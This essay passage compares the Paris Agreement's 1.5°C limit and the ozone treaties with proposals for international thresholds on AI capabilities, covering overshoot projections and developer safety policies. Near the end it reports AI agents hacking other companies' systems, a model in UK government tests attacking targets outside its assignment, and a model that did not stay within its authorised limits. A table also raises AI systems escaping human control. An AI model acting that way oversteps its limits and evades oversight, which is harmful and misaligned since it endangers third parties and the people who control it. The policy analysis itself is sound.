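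Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg ran an experiment on pledges and reviews like those of the Paris Agreement. The reviews affected what people pledged more than what they contributed, although people who pledged more also tended to contribute more. So voluntary promises may change what companies do, but probably by less than the companies promise.

Supporters of a weak line can reply that governments can tighten it later. The ozone treaties are the best example. They deal mainly with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, electronics and solvents:

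1. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments agreed to protect people and the environment from damage to the ozone layer. They set no limits on CFCs, and both supporters and opponents saw the result as symbolic.
2. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to halve CFC production and use by 1999, and named elimination as the ultimate objective.
3. In London in 1990, they agreed to end CFCs by 2000.
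4. In Copenhagen in 1992, they moved the date forward to 1996.

Governments took seven years to get from a general promise to an early date for ending CFCs, but Benveniste and colleagues cannot show that the goal itself caused this. In 1988 a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was thinning sooner and over more of the world than models had predicted. Campaigners in Britain then called for boycotts of spray cans. The British government had led the opposition to a European phase-out target in December 1987, but by 1989 it was one of the target's strongest supporters. The United States had banned CFC spray cans in 1978 and was already pushing for deep cuts elsewhere.

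No major power currently plays that role for AI thresholds. The White House accord followed reports that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into other companies' systems. That was a fairly serious warning, and the companies responded with a voluntary promise of better controls. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes their acknowledgment that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Congress could therefore make the audits compulsory. But the accord contains no limit for Congress to tighten, so someone would still have to propose one and persuade the US government to adopt it.

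Finke's treaty would work in the opposite order from the ozone agreements, with a strict cap first and gradual increases later. This is harder to win because most of the burden comes at the start. There is good reason to start strict, because a developer cannot take back a dangerous model after releasing it for anyone to download. The ozone layer, by contrast, slowly began to recover after countries stopped making CFCs, and scientists expect it to return to its level before the steep losses of the 1980s by about 2050.

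## What the limit has changed since 2015, now that it is expected to be exceeded

The Paris Agreement's temperature goal already included 1.5°C, so governments did not need to tighten it afterward, but they had to decide how to act on it. The lower limit led many governments and companies to make stricter plans, but few have cut emissions as fast as those plans implied, and the world will probably pass 1.5°C within the next few years.

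### From a temperature to a date

A finance minister can't do much with a temperature. The limit became more useful in 2018, when the IPCC translated it into net-zero carbon dioxide emissions by around 2050. (Net zero means that people remove as much as they still emit.)

Britain shows the effect most clearly, because it already had a law based on the older limit. In 2008 Parliament set a target of cutting emissions by 80% from 1990 levels by 2050, which its advisers had chosen with roughly 2°C in mind. A week after the IPCC's report, the government asked its Climate Change Committee whether the target was still strict enough. The committee recommended net zero by 2050, and Parliament made this law in June 2019. The committee might also have recommended a cut of more than 80% to stay "well below 2°C", so the 1.5°C limit may not explain the whole change.

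The EU, Japan and South Korea also chose 2050. China chose 2060 and India 2070, and both can argue that poorer countries should have longer. But if the IPCC's date is right for the world as a whole, other countries have to reach net zero before 2050 to make up for them, and few have offered to.

At the 2021 conference in Glasgow, the British hosts used the slogan "keep 1.5 alive". In the final text, governments resolved to pursue the 1.5°C limit and copied the IPCC's 2030 milestone for cutting carbon dioxide. They also asked each other to strengthen their 2030 targets within a year, but only about 30 did.

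Companies mostly encountered the limit through the Science Based Targets initiative, which approves corporate emission plans it finds strict enough. It used to approve plans for 2°C, but since July 2022 it has required 1.5°C for a company's own operations and the energy it buys. Under its standard method, this means cutting emissions by 4.2% of the starting level each year, compared with 2.5% for "well below 2°C", or 42% instead of 25% over ten years. But joining is voluntary, and in 2024 the initiative removed the net-zero commitments of more than 200 companies that had not submitted their plans on time.

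### How far the projections have fallen

Before Paris, the world was heading for about 4°C of warming by 2100. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) has since estimated every year where policies and pledges would lead. The estimates for 2024 and 2025 below come from UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), and those for 2026 from Último Segundo's *Emissões devem cair 18% até 2030 para frear aquecimento, diz ONU* (2026):

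| UNEP's report of | On existing policies | If governments keep their pledges | If they also reach net zero as promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | | 3–3.5°C | |
| 2021 | | 2.7°C | 2.2°C |
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C | |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C | |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6–2.7°C | 2.1°C |

The projection based on pledges has fallen by between 0.3 and 0.9°C since Paris. That is a large improvement, but 0.1°C of the fall between 2024 and 2025 came from UNEP's new methods, and UNEP expected the coming American withdrawal from the treaty to cancel another 0.1°C. It concluded that the new pledges had "barely moved the needle". The projection then rose in 2026. Anne Olhoff, a co-author, attributed the rise to the withdrawal and to upward revisions of past emissions, according to Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*.

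UNEP credits the Paris Agreement with a key role in lowering projections and encouraging renewable energy, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). The treaty probably did help, since it gave investors a reason to expect stricter policies everywhere. But solar power was already getting cheaper quickly in 2015, thanks largely to German subsidies and Chinese factories. Solar and wind have outpaced even the most optimistic forecasts since Paris, according to UNEP's summary of its 2026 report, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Companies and governments also had reasons other than the treaty to change their energy sources. A power company in Texas might build a solar farm because it is the cheapest option, China wanted to reduce smog, and European governments wanted to stop buying Russian gas after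 Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

The case for crediting the 1.5°C limit in particular is weaker still. A treaty with only a 2°C limit would also have had new plans every five years and public reports on emissions. The lower limit deserves credit only for decisions that would have been different under the higher one. The British law and the corporate targets are good candidates, but Britain produces only about 1% of the world's emissions, and many companies with approved targets would have made some cuts anyway. The islands' limit may well have lowered future warming by a small amount that nobody will ever be able to measure.

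Emissions have risen since 2015, but more slowly than before. They grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015, and have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their annual emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 increased theirs by 7.2 billion. These figures count all greenhouse gases, converted into the equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. The world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, about the same as in 2024, and UNEP considers it too early to tell whether emissions have peaked.

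### Close to the limit

In 2024, average warming over a single year exceeded 1.5°C for the first time, according to *Limiting the Magnitude and Duration of Overshoot Beyond 1.5°C* from JIRCAS, a Japanese agricultural research centre. This did not yet breach the limit, which is judged by the 20-year average, still about 1.4°C.

The world may already have begun to exceed the limit, though no one can yet confirm it. Eos' *The World Will Overshoot 1.5°C and Must Now Remove Carbon* reports that two studies from February 2025 concluded the world had probably entered the 20-year period whose average will exceed 1.5°C. One of the studies looked at earlier marks such as 1°C and found that the first single year above each mark fell within the first 20-year period whose average reached it.

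UNEP accepted the conclusion on 2 September 2026, when it published *Limiting Overshoot*. UN officials had long maintained that the world could still avoid passing 1.5°C, although experts disagreed, as Borenstein (2026), in *Global warming will exceed 1.5-degree limit, UN says*, recalls. The report now treats "overshoot, peak and decline" as the best remaining option:

1. Governments cut emissions immediately, including methane, which has a strong effect in the short term.
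2. Warming passes 1.5°C but peaks as low as possible, at about 1.8°C around the middle of the century.
3. People then remove more carbon dioxide from the air than they emit, for decades, until the temperature falls back below 1.5°C.

UNEP worked out the numbers in its yearly emissions report in October. All the cuts in this table are relative to 2025:

| | Cut by 2030 | Cut by 2035 | Cut by 2040 | Result |
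|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest overshoot still possible | 18% | 45% | 69% | peak of 1.7–1.8°C, then 1.5°C by 2100 |
| Staying below 2°C | 11% | 24% | 37% | peak of 1.9°C |
| Current pledges, all kept | 5–8% | 11–15% | | about 2.6°C by 2100 |

The lowest path would need emissions to fall by an average of 5.7% a year for ten years. In 2020, when lockdowns closed much of the world economy, carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 5%. Even on this path, UNEP estimates a 66% chance that peak warming stays within 1.7–1.8°C and about a 50% chance that warming returns to 1.5°C by 2100.

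Returning to 1.5°C also depends on removing some 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over the century, about eight years of current emissions, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). UNEP estimates that 200 billion tonnes change the temperature by about 0.1°C, so removing 320 billion would lower it by about 0.16°C. This is less than the drop from 1.8 to 1.5°C, partly because 1.7–1.8°C is a cautious figure for the peak, and the middle estimate would leave less warming to reverse. If the peak turned out higher, people would need to remove much more. Planting trees could lower the temperature by a tenth of a degree at most, and other scientists told Borenstein that the newer methods were unreliable and expensive.

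The two UNEP reports give different warming projections. In September, UNEP projected 1.8°C at best, assuming governments carried out all their plans and net-zero targets, according to Argus Media. A month later it expected the same promises to lead to 2.1°C, and a peak of 1.8°C required much more than governments had promised. Its projection for existing policies also rose, from 2.6 to 2.8°C. The reports probably drew on different models, and the later one is the safer guide to what present promises would achieve.

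The American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect on 27 January 2026 (Climate Resource, *One year on how the US Paris exit reshapes global climate projections*, 2026). UNEP estimates that changes in US policy have added 0.9 billion tonnes to the world's expected emissions in 2030 and 1.5 billion in 2035, and perhaps 0.1–0.2°C to eventual warming. The gap between what governments have pledged and what their policies would achieve has narrowed, but mostly because UNEP no longer counts the American pledge.

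### What the islands ask for now

Before Paris, AOSIS wanted warming never to reach 1.5°C. By July 2026 it was asking governments to limit how far and for how long they exceed it, and to return to "well below 1.5°C by 2100". It set out this position in AOSIS's *Submission on behalf of the Alliance of Small Island States* (2026) to the Belém Mission to 1.5, which governments had created the year before to find ways of strengthening and carrying out national plans. Its main requests on emissions were:

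- a standing effort by senior politicians to press governments that have not submitted a new plan, with a public count of those still missing
- full use of the energy measures that governments agreed in Dubai in 2023, such as tripling renewable capacity by 2030, which could avoid up to 0.9°C of warming together with cuts in methane
- a public tracker of progress that would continue after COP31
- action on coal and fossil fuel subsidies at home by the three governments in charge of the Mission, Azerbaijan, Brazil and Turkey.

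AOSIS also asked for grants to help islands adapt, because it expects private investors to cover only about 10% of the cost. And it suggested that a government may be committing an internationally wrongful act if it fails to submit a plan in line with 1.5°C. The ICJ's opinion gives this some support, but no court has yet held a government liable on that basis.

The submission relies on a scenario from Climate Analytics as evidence that a return is possible. In this scenario, the world reaches net-zero carbon dioxide before 2050. It starts five years later than the IPCC's older scenarios but catches up with them around 2040, because renewable energy has developed faster than expected. Climate Analytics has worked with the islands for years, so it isn't an independent source. UNEP's October report supports the general idea but gives only even odds of getting back to 1.5°C itself.

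When UNEP published the overshoot report, AOSIS called 1.5°C the "North Star" and insisted that overshoot must not become an excuse for inaction. It also wanted the IPCC to finish its next assessment in time for the next global stocktake, the five-yearly review of collective progress under the Paris Agreement, apparently because a well-timed review had been useful in 2015. But it also wrote of stabilising the climate "as close to 1.5°C as possible", which is softer than what it had asked for in July.

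The old slogan that islanders needed 1.5°C to stay alive now causes difficulties, because a government could reply that the islands are lost whatever it does. IPS's *What 1.5°C Overshoot Means for Small Islands* quotes Shobha Maharaj, a Caribbean scientist who helped to write the overshoot report, calling the limit "the line we were told represented survival". She argues that islands usually become uninhabitable gradually, long before they disappear, as salt gets into wells and gardens and high tides reach the roads. An extra tenth of a degree, or an extra decade above the limit, could therefore determine whether an aquifer stays fresh. This is a good answer to such a government, but it is harder to put in a slogan.

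### Should governments keep a goal they will miss?

Some critics of the limit think that an unreachable goal does harm. While officials said that 1.5°C was still within reach, anyone planning a port or a sea wall could reasonably have designed it for 1.5°C, and such structures last for decades. The goal also becomes less credible every time experts move its deadline. In 2026 UNEP replaced its old 1.5°C scenario, in which cuts would have started in 2020, with one that starts in 2025. That change alone reduced the 2035 gap between pledged emissions and the required level from 25 billion tonnes to 16 billion.

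A promise to return to 1.5°C can make this worse by letting today's leaders leave the hardest work to people who take office after 2050. Rob Jackson, a climate scientist at Stanford, compared overshoot to stopping a runaway train and then backing it up. He called this the best hope but said it was "absolutely not" likely.

Defenders of the limit can argue that it still matters after it is exceeded. If the treaty mentioned only 2°C, a peak of 1.8°C would be a success, and governments would have no further obligation to the islands. Because the text includes 1.5°C, the same peak is a failure that governments are expected to reverse. At COP30 in 2025 they resolved to limit "both the magnitude and the duration" of any overshoot (quoted by COP Universities Alliance). The limit also still supports the right policy once the world has passed it, since emissions should be cut quickly at 1.7°C just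 as at 1.4°C. Andrew Weaver of the University of Victoria told Borenstein that 1.5°C was never a "magical climate cliff", and that every tenth of a degree avoided means less damage.

Supporters of the limit also disagreed with one another. Climate Analytics' *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) criticizes UNEP for mentioning a fossil fuel phase-out only once and neglecting studies that show how warming could return to 1.5°C. Bill Hare, the organization's chief executive, advised Fletcher in Paris. He accepts that the breach is inevitable but worries that people who read only about the damage will give up.

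Keeping the goal seems right, mainly because dropping it would excuse the countries that caused the failure. But the critics are right about forecasts. A government can promise 1.5°C and still build its sea walls for 2.5°C, and officials who knew that the limit was out of reach should have admitted it earlier. The duty to return to 1.5°C has the same weakness as the original goal, because it has no firm date before 2100 and the treaty doesn't assign the carbon removal to anybody.

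### What can be undone

UNEP expects irreversible losses even if the world returns below 1.5°C, according to the Tyndall Centre's *Limiting Overshoot*. The sea will keep rising for centuries, and extinct species will not come back. UNEP says one of these losses, the "collapse of habitability" on low islands, has already begun, according to Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares*. Another 5–10 cm of sea-level rise by 2050 could double flooding across the Indian Ocean and the tropical Pacific.

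AI harms are mixed in a similar way:

| Harm | What people could undo | What they could not |
|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack shuts down a hospital or bank | They can repair systems and restore data from backups | Deaths during the shutdown, and the leak of private records |
| A dangerous model runs only on its developer's computers | The developer can restrict it or switch it off | Whatever users have already done with it |
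| A dangerous model is free to download | Very little, since nobody can recall every copy | The spread of the model |
| Someone uses AI to design a virus | Vaccines and quarantine may end the outbreak | The deaths, and the knowledge of how to make the virus |
| AI systems escape human control | Possibly everything, if people can find and stop every copy | Possibly nothing, if they can't |

Climate overshoot is at least gradual. Another year above 1.5°C does roughly predictable extra damage, so governments can still limit the harm after exceeding it. A dangerous AI model might be in use for a year with no serious consequences, or it might cause a catastrophe in its first week.

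The advice to keep an overshoot short still applies to AI, but for a different reason. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a model above some threshold brings a 1% chance of disaster each month. The total chance is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6%, over six months and 1 − 0.99²⁴, or about 21%, over two years. Withdrawing the model after six months rather than two years avoids most of that risk, even though nobody could repair the damage if the disaster happened. But this works only if the developer can withdraw the model. If people have downloaded it or thieves have copied it, the risk keeps accumulating.

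### What developers did when they reached their thresholds

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the best example so far of a model reaching a company's top threshold. In early August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. It confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached that level and began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities.

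Those restrictions matter a lot. Britain's AI Security Institute tested an earlier version of the model with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In a simulated network, the model completed an attack nobody had asked for, on targets outside its assignment, in 29.2% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The figure for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%. OpenAI followed its own rules, but people outside the company have to hope the filters keep working.

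Anthropic had pledged in its safety policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it changed this rule before the rule became inconvenient in practice. Under the version that took effect in February 2026, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A serious argument for the change is that a careful developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. Large emitters have used much the same reasoning for thirty years, and if every developer adopts it, none will stop first.

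Both companies have also stopped some work for safety reasons. In August Anthropic announced that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Reuters report citing the Wall Street Journal. These decisions were costly and probably good, but the companies decided when to stop and for how long, and no foreign government had a right to be consulted.

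The 1.5°C limit was harder to change than a threshold a company sets for itself. The United States could leave the Paris Agreement, but it could not remove 1.5°C from the text by itself, so the islands can still measure every country, including the United States, against the limit agreed in 2015. If a company rewrites its own threshold, a small state that relied on the old version can only complain. A treaty on AI thresholds would at least protect states without frontier developers from such one-sided changes, even if it were as poorly enforced as the Paris goal.

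### Seven years and seven months

AOSIS first demanded a 1.5°C limit in 2008, and the limit entered the treaty text in 2015. UNEP estimates that seven years of emissions at the current level add about 0.14°C to peak warming, so the delay did harm, but the argument for 1.5°C still made sense in 2015.

In February 2026 OpenAI treated a newly released model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution, and about seven months later, in September, it had one at the Critical level. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the time horizon of the best models has doubled about every 196 days since 2019. At that rate, it would double 13 times in seven years, growing roughly 8,000-fold. Even if dangerous abilities grew a hundred times less than that, the best models would be far past a threshold that had seemed strict at the start of a campaign of that length.

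A group of states that had begun in February to campaign against releasing Critical models would barely have organized by the time OpenAI released one. The states could avoid this by targeting a level of ability that no developer has reached yet. That would also be easier for developers to accept, since no company would have to withdraw a product. However, unlike the islands, which could show other governments their flooded streets, these states would have no victims to point to, and many governments would regard the danger as science fiction.
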